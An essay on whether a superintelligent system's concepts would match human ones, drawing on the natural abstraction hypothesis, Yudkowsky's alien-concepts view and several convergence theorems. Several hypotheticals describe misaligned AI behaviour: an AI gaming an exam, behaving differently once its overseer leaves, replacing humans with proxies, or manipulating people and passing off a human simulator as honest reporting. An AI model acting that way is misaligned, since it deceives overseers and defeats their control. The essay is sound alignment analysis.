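# Whether a superintelligent system's model of the world would agree with ours where it matters

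## The question and what would count as agreement

Any system that learns to predict its surroundings forms some model of them, and two systems can form different models of the same surroundings. People divide the world into objects, substances, other people and what those people intend. An artificial system far more capable than any person may or may not divide it in much the same way. Whether it would is a question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and many of the field's plans depend on the answer.

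In 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, traced most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky back to this question. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI, on its present course, to end in disaster. Wentworth's best guess, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, is that Yudkowsky expects AI systems to work with concepts fundamentally alien to human ones, "at least in the places which matter". He quotes a line from the list of dangers that Yudkowsky published as *AGI ruin* (2022): the AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". (Yudkowsky, answering under the post, expected some overlap on things like electrons and much less on concepts that depend on the mind using them.)

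Wentworth works through an extreme case of Yudkowsky being right, in which human concepts have no faithful translation into the system's own. An instruction in English then has no exact counterpart inside the system, so the system cannot follow it faithfully even if it is disposed to obey. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would keep around whatever its own nearest concept picks out, and might replace us with something easier to maintain that no person would call human. Researchers who looked inside the system to check on it would find rough correlations with human ideas, but these would fail in unfamiliar conditions. About the only way out is a goal simple enough to translate anyway, and Wentworth says Yudkowsky has some hope of this for corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from people. Wentworth finds a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world.

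Wentworth concedes that the extreme case is too simple. If the alien view is correct, he expects that a translation exists but is very long, so anyone trying to instil a human concept in the system would need very high precision. If the alien view is wrong, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation, and all those technical approaches become possible again, though still unsolved. He gives the alien view a probability of about 10 to 20%.

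### The terms

A *world model* is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen, including what would follow from its own actions. Researchers define the term differently. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires an internal state that summarises more than the present observation, a way for that state to change over time, and a link from actions to consequences. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) do not require the link to actions, but they say accurate prediction is not enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The broader definition given first suits a question about future systems better, because it assumes nothing about how they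 work inside.

An *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations from which a world model is built. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as designed, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. A physicist could make the same prediction from brass, springs and the laws of motion. The two ontologies share almost nothing, but they give the same answer in an ordinary bedroom. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, only the physicist's description would be useful. A *regime* is a range of conditions in which someone has tested a model, such as everyday temperatures. The clock example shows why agreement inside one regime does not guarantee agreement outside it.

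A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas, the bias of a die, or a person's intention. Whether a quantity is latent depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of Neptune, which was latent for most astronomers of the day but observable for Johann Galle once he had access to his telescope.

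*Superintelligence* here means a system that far outperforms the best people at nearly every intellectual task. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that AI able to do science and engineering as people do would probably reach that level at once or very quickly. Nobody has such a system to examine, so all the evidence about its world model is indirect.

The optimistic side of the dispute is called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divided it into three claims: many kinds of mind in our physical world converge on roughly the same high-level concepts; these are mostly the concepts people use; and they mostly come from information that stays relevant at a distance. His example was the water bottle on his desk. It contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 followed by 23 zeros), yet six numbers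 are enough to give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

### Three senses of agreement

In the discussion under his 2024 post, Wentworth proposed a toy case that separates several things people mean when they ask whether an AI would "share our concepts". The case is an AI that models the entire world directly as quantum fields, from which modern physics builds all particles. Nobody, including Wentworth, expects to build one, because the computation would be infeasible. Dennett had used similar beings decades earlier. In a passage quoted by Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, his Martians are such good physicists that they see Wall Street as particles milling about, and they can forecast the closing Dow Jones days ahead without ever treating a broker as someone with beliefs.

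*Agreement in prediction* means that two models give the same probabilities to the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, write it as P(X = x | M_A) = P(X = x | M_B) for every possible observation x, where M_A and M_B are the two models. For example, if a person expects the driver at the red light to brake and the quantum-field AI expects a certain region of field activity to slow down, their forecasts match. The forecasts cannot match everywhere, because the AI predicts better than people do and must differ from them where they are wrong. A claim of agreement in prediction therefore needs a list of the observations it covers, and Wentworth and Lorell allow the models to differ on others.

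Two systems can make identical predictions and still model the world differently inside, a point that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. For example, one learner might predict coin tosses using a latent variable for the coin's bias, treating every possible bias as equally likely at first and updating those probabilities after each toss. Another might have no such variable and keep only a tally, giving heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. Their forecasts will always be identical, though only the first learner has a concept of bias.

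*Translatability* is a stricter standard. It requires that one can compute a concept in one model, at least approximately, from the concepts in the other. The quantum-field AI probably meets it, in a sense. Its model contains people because it contains the fields that make them up, and some function of those fields picks out each person. But the translation works in only one direction. One can work out from the fields that a man is sitting in the chair, but countless states of the fields fit that description.

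The trouble with this sense is that it can be had too cheaply. Li and colleagues run into the problem when they define what it is for a network to contain a world model: if any function at all may connect the network's internal activity to the thing modelled, the definition becomes trivial. They therefore admit only simple functions, typically linear ones. The same restriction matters here. One participant in the discussion objected that an AI which simulates people as a matter of routine obviously has room for the translation, and that one could put moral questions to a simulated philosopher. That seems right about room, but it leaves the problem of picking the philosopher out. To state a human goal for this AI, Wentworth said, we would need a full specification at the level of quantum fields. How long a translation is, and whether anyone can find it, matter at least as much as whether it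 exists. (Wentworth and Lorell prove when one learner can guarantee that its latent variables have a translation from another's, a result about what they call natural latents.)

*Agreement in use* means that both systems think in the same concepts. The quantum-field AI fails here. It could pass a mechanics exam without using the concepts of block or pulley, by treating the examiner as a physical system and working out which ink marks would lead it to award full credit. Wentworth said he was playing devil's advocate with this example, and that his own median expectation was less strange. But a network can also fail in more ordinary ways. Li and colleagues describe one whose internal state has two halves. One half contains a good world model, but the stages that produce the output read only the other half. An outsider could decode the model even though it plays no part in what the network does.

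Someone asked Wentworth why use should matter if the AI gets the same results. He replied that "the same results" is measured against the goal as the AI represents it. An AI asked to optimise a company in a way we would accept after long deliberation may have its own notion of what the company is and of what counts as our accepting. The questioner was not persuaded, because a capable AI could predict whether a human would say that X is part of the company. That is a good answer for familiar cases, but whether it covers unfamiliar ones depends on which places one counts as "the places which matter".

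### Where it matters

Wentworth does not explain that phrase, and it has at least three readings. All of them share the idea of a *decision-relevant scenario*, a situation in which a difference between two models would change which action is chosen or how someone values its outcome. Two models may differ over the position of every air molecule in a room without changing either.

On the most concrete reading, "where it matters" means the situations in which a system takes high-stakes actions. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful system working in dangerous domains will inevitably face problems unlike those in its training. An AI that designs a new pathogen-killing molecule or runs a national power grid through a failure is in the same position as the clock full of helium. Its model may have agreed with ours in every case anyone checked, but those cases were mild. This worry is mainly about prediction,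 and measurement can partly address it.

The phrase "where it matters" can also refer to the concepts in which people state their goals. Wentworth remarked in the AXRP interview that he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not much about fluctuations of quantum fields. Many such concepts are latent variables, meaning that people don't observe them directly, which makes them hard to convey by example. In *The Pointers Problem* he imagines an AI that shows him pictures of two possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one, a genocide is under way in a remote country. The pictures do not show it, so he ranks the worlds equally, although he would much prefer the one without the genocide. AI developers have the same problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states that they cannot make an AI's training depend directly on anything that is latent for them. A further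 difficulty is that some concepts are *reflective*, meaning that their boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one example, and Yudkowsky counts human values as another. On this reading, a system could agree with us about all of physics and chemistry and still differ from us where it matters.

The last reading is the hardest to test. A powerful agent changes the world, and may create situations that no human concept was formed to handle. One commenter noted that people already mean different things by "human" and will differ more once technology can produce variations on humans. Another returned to the quantum-field AI and supposed that its builders had trained it to match a human overseer's approval. While the overseer is present, the AI has a real person's judgement to predict. Once he leaves, "would a human approve?" refers to whatever the AI happened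 to learn. That might be the overseer's judgement, or it might be the sound waves in one part of one room, which matched his judgement perfectly while he stood there talking. The commenter's opponent replied that someone could always be present, and that a company whose product began to fail on new data would have every incentive to fix it. That reply works for failures people can recognise, but it is much weaker for outcomes too complex for any overseer to judge, which are the ones a superintelligence would be most likely to produce.

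An AI can share our model of the world in all three senses and not share our goals. Another participant distinguished an AI that can predict how people would rate an outcome from an AI whose goal is to bring about outcomes that people rate highly. Any AI that predicts people well can do the first, and one trying to manipulate us would need that ability as much as one trying to help. Wentworth, the more hopeful party to the dispute, wrote in the same discussion that he does not expect training like today's machine learning to reliably give an AI whatever goal its builders choose. Agreement would therefore not make a system safe by itself. It would mean that the system has concepts in which someone could state a human goal, but its builders would still have to give it that goal.

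### What each kind of evidence could show

Arguments based on the pressure to predict well bear most directly on agreement in prediction, because training that penalises wrong forecasts pushes any two good learners towards the same forecasts. Extending these arguments to shared concepts requires a further premise about resources, for instance that a system with limited memory does better to track the six numbers that describe a water bottle than to track its particles. Theorems can prove translatability for learners that meet their conditions, but those conditions can be demanding. Wentworth and Lorell, for example, assume two learners that already agree about the observations and about how to divide them into parts.

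History provides examples of *successive models*, where one model replaced another because it predicted better. Physicists can still recover Newton's gravity from general relativity in the appropriate limit. This is translatability between a worse model and a better one, which we would hope to have with a superintelligence. But people made both theories, so this history is weaker evidence about other kinds of mind. The mathematics of approximation helps with two narrower questions, namely whether a long series of models, each close to the one before, must converge, and how small a difference in prediction can reverse a decision.

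Experiments on trained networks can test for agreement in use, which the other methods mostly cannot. A researcher can train a simple function, a *probe*, to read a human concept from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the concept is translatable. Changing the activity and watching the output then shows whether the network uses the concept. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive. The network was therefore using the concept, though the concept determined only the tone of the text, not each next character.

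Researchers often compare networks with people using *representational similarity*, a score of how closely a network's internal activity matches another network's, or a person's brain recordings, on the same inputs. A high score is evidence that the two representations can be translated into each other for the inputs tested, but weaker evidence that they are used in the same way. Networks that already surpass people at some narrow task deserve the most attention here because they are the closest we have to a superintelligent system. But we can test even these networks only in situations we know how to set up.

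## Arguments from what prediction rewards

Training usually makes a system better at predicting whatever its builders test it on, and both sides of the dispute argue from this fact. Wentworth and others argue that the world has a structure every efficient predictor must use, so people and machines will form similar concepts. Their critics reply that training for prediction leads a strong predictor beyond human concepts, or does nothing to preserve the concepts people care about most.

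### The case for agreement

The argument begins with how little about a thing matters at a distance. An astronomer who wants to predict a planet's path can treat its star as a point with a certain mass, because the currents of gas inside the star have almost no effect that far out. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on the evidence for Wentworth's claim, uses this example and adds that the same point mass helps to predict all sorts of other distant objects. In symbols, let X be the full state of the star and Y something far away. A summary f(X) is enough for predicting Y if

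P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which means that someone who knows the summary gains nothing from the remaining detail. A good abstraction is a short summary for which this holds, at least roughly, for a great many different Ys.

The argument works only if the world allows such summaries. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, treats this as an empirical finding and says something like it must often be true for science to work as it does. For example, a chemist can repeat a colleague's experiment without putting every molecule in the same place. Few people in the dispute deny this premise.

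The argument also depends on predictors having limited memory and computing power, since a system without limits could track every particle and skip the summaries. Wentworth concedes part of this point. He expects AI systems to use some concepts that are new to us but that a person could learn, at least until the systems' hardware is large enough to handle abstractions that do not fit in a human brain. That exception is a problem for the argument, because a superintelligence may have such hardware. But even a system with a million times our memory could not come close to storing the position of every particle in a bottle of water, so it would need summaries too, though perhaps longer ones than ours.

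The most criticised premise is that different predictors will find the same summaries, and that these are mostly the ones people use. Differences in goals may matter less than one would expect. In the strategy game StarCraft, an example of Wentworth's that the essay repeats, resources are mainly what matters over long periods, so a program needs to keep track of them whatever its plan for winning. Differences in what a system can observe matter more. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the hypothetical example of two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first forms a concept of blue, the cause is obviously the camera, so this is probably not evidence against the hypothesis. Similarly, Wentworth argues that people who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but will recognise it as a distinct thing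 as soon as they go somewhere snowy.

These replies protect the hypothesis by narrowing it to learners with similar data. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that convergence will probably depend heavily on how far an AI's data and knowledge match our own. The essay also reports John Maxwell's distinction between a *unique* and a *useful* version of the hypothesis. On the unique version, people and AIs will both arrive at one definitive set of abstractions. On the useful version, the world offers a fairly small stock of good abstractions, and an AI that searches widely enough has a good chance of finding ours among them. The useful version is easier to believe but supports a weaker conclusion, because an AI could find our concepts, making translation possible, and still do most of its thinking in others from the same stock.

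Wentworth has put numbers on his confidence at least twice. The essay said he was about 70% confident that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. He corrected this in a comment around the end of 2021, saying that the 70% had been for the natural abstraction hypothesis plus the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and that he now gave that at least 85%. He was less certain about human values themselves. Any good predictor might have a concept of a forest, for example, but how much a given person would sacrifice to save one is a fact about that person. In 2024, he put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at 10 to 20%. The two estimates are roughly consistent, but both are personal judgements. Elsewhere he calls himself agnostic about values and hopes experiments will show which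 value-laden concepts are natural before anyone builds a superhuman system.

### Yudkowsky's graded reply

Yudkowsky accepts part of this. In a 2024 comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he expects some noticeable overlap in concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find "distinct thoughts in there about electrons". He expects more mismatch in concepts about actions and what one can do with things. He doesn't explain why, but "within reach" means something different to a creature with arms than to a system without them, and another commenter noted that an AI will have completely different sensors and means of acting.

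He expects by far the largest mismatch in reflective concepts. He argues that easiness is not a property of the environment, and that an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It may therefore lack any notion of "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well seven kinds of method work on them, or by whether it can predict them at all. He then partly withdraws this example, because "easy to understand" may be general enough to have a counterpart in the AI's model. He considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

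Martin Randall pointed out in a comment that the reply is much milder than the 2022 line about an AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". The grading also makes the claim easier to dispute one part at a time.

One can doubt that values are reflective. Someone asked why we couldn't describe what humans value as we would describe the behaviour of any other animal. The answer was that people want some control over their own futures, and that much of what they want concerns their own inner states, such as being happy or free of pain. By contrast, the goal of a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the universe involves almost nothing of this kind. The boundary between reflective and non-reflective concepts is blurry, though. One participant listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective, and Randall objected to the last. After a Catholic annulment and a legal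 divorce, a priest may say that the couple were never married and a neighbour may say that they were, depending on how each weighs religion against law. Many everyday social concepts seem to be a little reflective in this way.

A better objection accepts that values are reflective but holds that an AI would still represent them. If the AI's environment contains people, what they find easy is a fact about that environment. Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, thought he could learn to predict what an intelligent extraterrestrial finds easy, or considers ethical, without the machinery he uses to examine his own mind. Lucius Bushnaq argued that anything that depends strongly on human behaviour also depends on what is inside humans. Humans act enough like agents with goals that treating them as such saves computation, so he thought an efficient predictor of markets or elections should contain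 human values as fairly explicit variables. With less confidence, he expected it also to represent what people would value after more thought, just as he can foresee some of what his young cousin will care about as an adult.

A sceptic answered that what people pursue is often very different from what they profess to value. Bushnaq replied that a predictor needs to know both. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in forecasting the mistakes students will make, and knowing what people are trying to express similarly helps in forecasting how they will misdescribe their values.

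Charlie Steiner raised a harder problem, which is that the same behaviour can fit different accounts of what someone values. He compared people to a thermostat. We can say that it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, or only its sensor to read 20, and nothing in its normal operation decides between these. A person who drives to work might value survival and misjudge the risk, or might judge the risk well and value survival less. His opponent thought that evidence about the brain and evolution could settle such cases. Steiner replied that this evidence helps only once someone has decided how to interpret other evolved creatures. I think this limits Bushnaq's argument without defeating it. A system under pressure to predict has reason to model whatever drives human behaviour. But if several ways of separating our values from our errors predict equally well, it has no reason to choose the one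 we would endorse.

Even if minds that have to model humans converge on our reflective concepts, an AI could use those concepts differently from the way we do. A farmer can know what frightens a cow, and use that knowledge to design a better gate, without being frightened of the same things. If an AI similarly knew what humans find "easy to understand" or "worth living for" without finding those things so itself, our reflective concepts could be translated into its model, but agreement in use would still fail for the concepts where Yudkowsky expected it to fail.

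### The argument from lower error

A further argument, from a commenter under the same post, accepts that prediction pushes strong minds towards shared concepts and denies that those concepts are ours. It goes like this:

1. People think about the world in some ontology, and the model they build from it has a certain amount of prediction error.
2. A powerful AI will want much lower error than that.
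3. Much lower error requires a different ontology, and every ontology that gets the error low enough is very different from ours, whether because it is simple in an unfamiliar way or because it is extremely complex.

The commenter illustrated this with a four-year-old who divides people into Good and Evil. When the government does bad things, the child thinks it's because there are Evil people in it, and that the remedy is to replace them with Good people. An adult can follow this reasoning and still think it has nothing to do with how governments work. A superintelligence might understand us in the same way, reconstructing our model accurately but also seeing that what we say we want makes sense only inside that model. The commenter expected very powerful AIs to have models of the world that were similar to one another's but not to ours.

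The argument depends on its third step, which is too strong. A model's errors can shrink a great deal without any change in its ontology. Weather forecasters today do far better than those of fifty years ago, but they still work with temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, which they measure in more places and feed into faster computers. The example of the four-year-old supports only the claim that the parts of a model that predict badly get replaced, since the adult has dropped Good people and Evil people but kept mothers, dogs, rain, promises and the government.

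That is still a serious worry, because our predictions may be worst about the things we most want to talk about. One participant guessed that our understanding of set theory might be fine while our understanding of agency and goals is not. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses a curve drawn by Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, that shows how readable a model's concepts are to people as the model gets stronger. Very simple models are readable, somewhat stronger ones use confused concepts, and readability rises again near the human level. Under a very strong form of the hypothesis, readability would stay high beyond that point in some cases. The essay calls this quite unlikely, especially for tasks where people have little prior knowledge, and cites quantum mechanics, where everyday experience gives us poor intuitions.

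Even if its third step is granted, the argument doesn't show that different concepts would lead to bad outcomes. The commenter acknowledged that two inferences were missing, one from an AI being good at optimising to its goals and plans being framed in a low-error ontology, and another from that ontology being alien to ours to a future with roughly no value for us. Someone else in the thread said that, other things being equal, we should prefer an AI whose ontology is better than ours, and the commenter agreed. Two models that are both nearly right must also give nearly the same predictions, however different their concepts. The argument gives a reason to doubt that the AI would use our concepts. On this argument, the AI could still reconstruct them, and a more hopeful reply starts from there.

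### Could a system that predicts us translate for us?

A system that can predict what people would say about anything can presumably answer questions in our terms, in which case its own ontology may not matter. Dukakis developed this objection by arguing that a network learning from human text has to translate its own model into English words at every step, so training exercises that translation. He also expected the pressure towards simple solutions to bias the network's internal concepts towards those of an English speaker. Another participant observed that a five-year-old can ask an adult for something heavy without being able to define "heavy" as an adult would.

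A stronger published version of this objection, which its author summarised under the post, is that an AI whose ontology had nothing in common with ours could not understand our books, equations or experiments. It would have to develop science from scratch, which might take decades or centuries because experiments take time. An AI that can use our science must therefore have some grasp of our concepts, and one that can grasp electrons from our textbooks can probably grasp our values too. This argument is effective against the extreme view that no translation exists, but it does little against the view Wentworth actually attributes to Yudkowsky, which is that a faithful translation exists but is very long.

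We normally find out what other people believe by asking them. Del Rivo (2024) notes in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* that this works only if they are honest, have a language, and roughly share our ontology. Today's systems have language, but it is uncertain whether they are honest or share our ontology. Del Rivo asks whether an AI that answers our questions is a *direct translator*, which reports what is in its own model, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would say. Both give the same answers to questions that people can check, so ordinary training cannot distinguish them.

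The same problem arises when builders try to teach an AI human values through feedback. An AI that can find the concept of human values can also find the concept of what humans say about values. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that the second concept is likely to score better, because feedback consists of things humans say. For this reason, Wentworth put the chance of success at only 10 to 20% for *alignment by default*, a scheme in which one network learns a simple representation of human values by prediction and another learns to use it as a goal. That estimate already assumes the first network has such a representation.

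Dukakis thought that ordinary engineering practice would catch such failures. Developers hold back some of their data, test the network on it, and change the design if it does badly. His opponent replied that the held-back data usually come from the same source as the training data, so any accidental feature that correlates with human approval in one will correlate with it in the other. He added that if the question is what a person *would* have accepted in a situation that no person ever sees, there is never a right answer to include in a test set. Dukakis still expected such failures to arrive very late, if at all, and to be fairly obvious when they did.

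How worrying the absent overseer is depends on what one already believes about AI concepts. His opponent's example was the quantum-field AI, and he conceded that a network with a more plausible ontology might learn the overseer's actual beliefs. The counter-reply is therefore not independent evidence that AI concepts will be alien, but it does undermine the hopeful side's inference that an AI that answers correctly while people are present will still do so once they are gone.

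### Where the training data comes from

It matters what a system is learning to predict, but all these arguments treat prediction as a single task. Today's networks learn from photographs of scenes people found worth photographing, taken with cameras that record the wavelengths human eyes can see. Their audio comes from microphones that cover roughly the range of human hearing. The text comes from people writing about what interests them. Even a collection that added medical scans, satellite images and protein structures would contain only what people chose to measure, with instruments they built according to their own theories.

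Sceptics about convergence use this to explain why AI concepts look familiar. Separately trained networks often resemble one another, but if they all learned from the same human record, the resemblance may reflect that record more than any structure that every mind must find. A network trained only on simulated quantum systems, or on the large-scale distribution of galaxies, might form concepts with no counterpart in ordinary language. On this view, AI systems resemble us now because of how companies train them, and the resemblance could fade once a system designs its own instruments and chooses what to measure. More data would not necessarily restore it, since physicists' own theories for different scales do not always connect smoothly.

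The best answer is that people do not choose what an instrument records, even though they choose where to point it. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson tried to get rid of a persistent noise in a radio antenna, and it turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. Much of the human record surprised the people who recorded it. A system that gathers new data can also keep what it learned from the old, just as people who see snow for the first time add a concept and keep the ones they had. An AI that studied galaxies would need new concepts for them, but it would still need something like our concepts of trees, money and promises to predict what happens in a town.

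I find this answer convincing for the near future and for concepts of ordinary things, but less so for a system powerful enough to change what it has to predict. Human concepts help such a system predict what happens next because people affect it. The more the system itself decides what happens, the less its forecasts depend on understanding people.

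## Theorems on when two learners must agree

Some of these questions have proven answers for idealised learners. It is fairly easy to guarantee that two learners will make the same predictions, but much harder to guarantee anything about their concepts.

### Learners who see the same data

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who start with different beliefs and then watch the same stream of data for ever. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on their theorem, describes the two people by P and Q, the probabilities that each initially gives to everything the infinite stream might do. After each observation they update by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Let dₙ be the largest gap, after n observations, between their probabilities for any future event A:

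dₙ = max over A of |P(A | x₁…xₙ) − Q(A | x₁…xₙ)|.

Suppose Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, meaning that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. Then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to Q. If absolute continuity holds in both directions, each person can be certain that they will end up agreeing.

The proof uses the ratio Zₙ = Q(x₁…xₙ)/P(x₁…xₙ), which measures how much better Q has predicted the data so far than P has. Under P, the ratio's expected next value always equals its present value, and a non-negative quantity with that property must eventually settle down. The gap dₙ is half the further distance the ratio is expected to move under P, divided by its present value, so the gap closes as the ratio settles. Intuitively, if the two people still disagreed about the future, new data would keep favouring one of them and the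 ratio would keep moving. Absolute continuity stops the ratio from growing without limit.

Two learners can agree about the next observation long before they agree about the whole future sequence. In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time, an optimist expects 89%, and the true rate is 65%. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about 0.01. But dₙ has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, because it also covers long-run events, such as the long-run share of heads being below some value close to 0.64. It shrinks roughly as 5.85/√n, so it would take about 340,000 flips to reach 0.01.

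Absolute continuity also requires more than agreement about which finite sequences are possible. Suppose one person is certain that a coin's bias is 0.6 and another is certain that it is 0.7. Both think every finite run of flips is possible, yet dₙ stays at 1 forever because each is certain of a different long-run frequency. The general reason, given in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is that a hypothesis with an initial probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the evidence. People do not assign probabilities to infinite streams of data, but someone who has never thought of a hypothesis is in a similar position to someone who gives it a probability of zero. If a superintelligence considered a true hypothesis that no person had thought of, its forecasts need not merge with ours.

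Ray Solomonoff's way to avoid ruling out the truth was to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. His learner gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x on some fixed general-purpose computer, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Every program that fits the data counts, but a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight.

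Solomonoff's learner makes at most K mistakes on any sequence of 0s and 1s that a program can produce, where K is the length of the shortest such program, called the sequence's *Kolmogorov complexity*. The learner gives a program of length L a weight of 2^(−L) and always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, the programs that predicted wrongly drop out, taking at least half of the remaining weight with them. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes no more than 2^(−m) is left. The shortest correct program never drops out, and its weight is 2^(−K). So 2^(−K) ≤ 2^(−m), and m is at most K.

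Two Solomonoff learners may use different computers and therefore disagree about which programs are short. If the shortest program for an infinite sequence is K₁ bits long on one computer and K₂ on the other, the learners can differ on at most K₁ + K₂ predictions, because whenever they differ one of them is wrong. They therefore agree on all but finitely many predictions, even without a shared ontology. This bound is less useful in practice because, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, nothing guarantees fewer than m mistakes if the shortest program is longer than m bits. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, so real systems can at best approximate it.

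These learners can also predict well without settling on an explanation. Solomonoff's learner averages over all the programs that still fit the data. A learner could instead adopt the single hypothesis with the best trade-off between simplicity and fit, as many scientists would. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports that such a learner can keep changing its hypothesis forever.

### Actions nobody has tried

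The results above concern the data that the learners receive, but a world model must also predict what would follow from actions the system never takes. Leike and Hutter study this difference using AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter designed by extending Solomonoff's predictor to choose actions. AIXI takes whichever action it expects to bring the most future reward. It learns to predict the results of its own actions almost perfectly, but in general it does not learn the value of actions it never takes.

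Leike and Hutter prove that a poor choice of initial beliefs can have arbitrarily bad effects. For example, a robot that always turns left in a corridor might start with beliefs that give most of their weight to a world that behaves normally while the robot turns left, but never yields any reward again once it turns right. As long as the robot turns left, it observes exactly what it would in the normal world, so it can't learn which world it is in. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this world has ten times the weight of the normal one, the robot expects a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from turning right. It will therefore keep turning left as long as it expects more than that from turning left. Leike and Hutter call such beliefs a *dogmatic prior* and show how to construct one for any behaviour a computer can carry out, while still giving some weight to every computable environment.

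Suppose a second learner with ordinary beliefs watches the same robot. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to the two learners, and they will agree about everything that happens. But however long they watch, they will still disagree about turning right, and that disagreement is relevant to decisions.

Leike and Hutter deliberately chose a prior that causes problems, and a system trained on human records would know the results of many actions it had not taken itself. Exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. This works well in a corridor but is much less attractive when the untried action is to release an engineered organism. We would most want our model and a superintelligence's to agree about actions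 of that kind.

### What competence requires

A system that reliably meets many different goals must have information about actions it has not yet taken. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem about agents of any design in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal may be to reach a state, to do several things in order, or to achieve any one of several alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

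An agent counts as competent up to depth n if its chance of meeting any goal of that depth or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another given state. By looking only at which actions the agent chooses for which goals, an outsider can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

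If the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals of depth up to 101, the error for an outcome with an even chance is at most 0.1, and this bound shrinks as the goals get longer. Even an agent that usually fails must encode a very accurate model if its success rate on long enough goals is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible agent's.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot might have the goal of pulling a lever 100 times and having a light come on either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, and have to commit to one alternative before it starts. A competent robot will pick the more likely alternative. The questioner then repeats the question with 31 in place of 30, then 32, until the robot's choice switches. The switching point shows roughly how often the lever turns on the light, and the questioner can find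 it from the robot's choices without anyone pulling the lever. Two competent agents must therefore encode nearly the same probabilities for the same environment, including those for actions neither has taken.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next state needs no such model. Even perfect choices by such an agent give no information about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents violated the theorem's condition by failing completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n, so the result seems fairly robust. The theorem also improves on Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970), which aimed at the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues point out that the earlier theorem shows only that an agent's action is a fixed function of the state, and that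 such a function may prescribe the same action in every state.

The list of states is the most important assumption here, since the questioner uses it both to set the goals and to write down the estimate. If people could give the quantum-field AI goals about levers and lights, and it reliably met them, they could extract accurate probabilities about levers and lights from its choices, even if it had no concept of either. The theorem therefore supports agreement on predictions stated in our terms, for goals we know how to state. Richens and colleagues caution that it shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, and that the agent may not use that model to plan.

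They also assume that the agent can see the whole state, which leaves out latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. The new result requires competence at fewer goals, and its error falls faster, in proportion to log n/n. But an unseen quantity is a smaller problem than an unfamiliar ontology, since people can agree on what the possible states are without seeing which one is actual.

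The theorem is also weak for rare events. For the agent in the numerical example, the error bound on an outcome with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.006, six times the probability. The agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand disaster as impossible and still satisfy every condition of the theorem.

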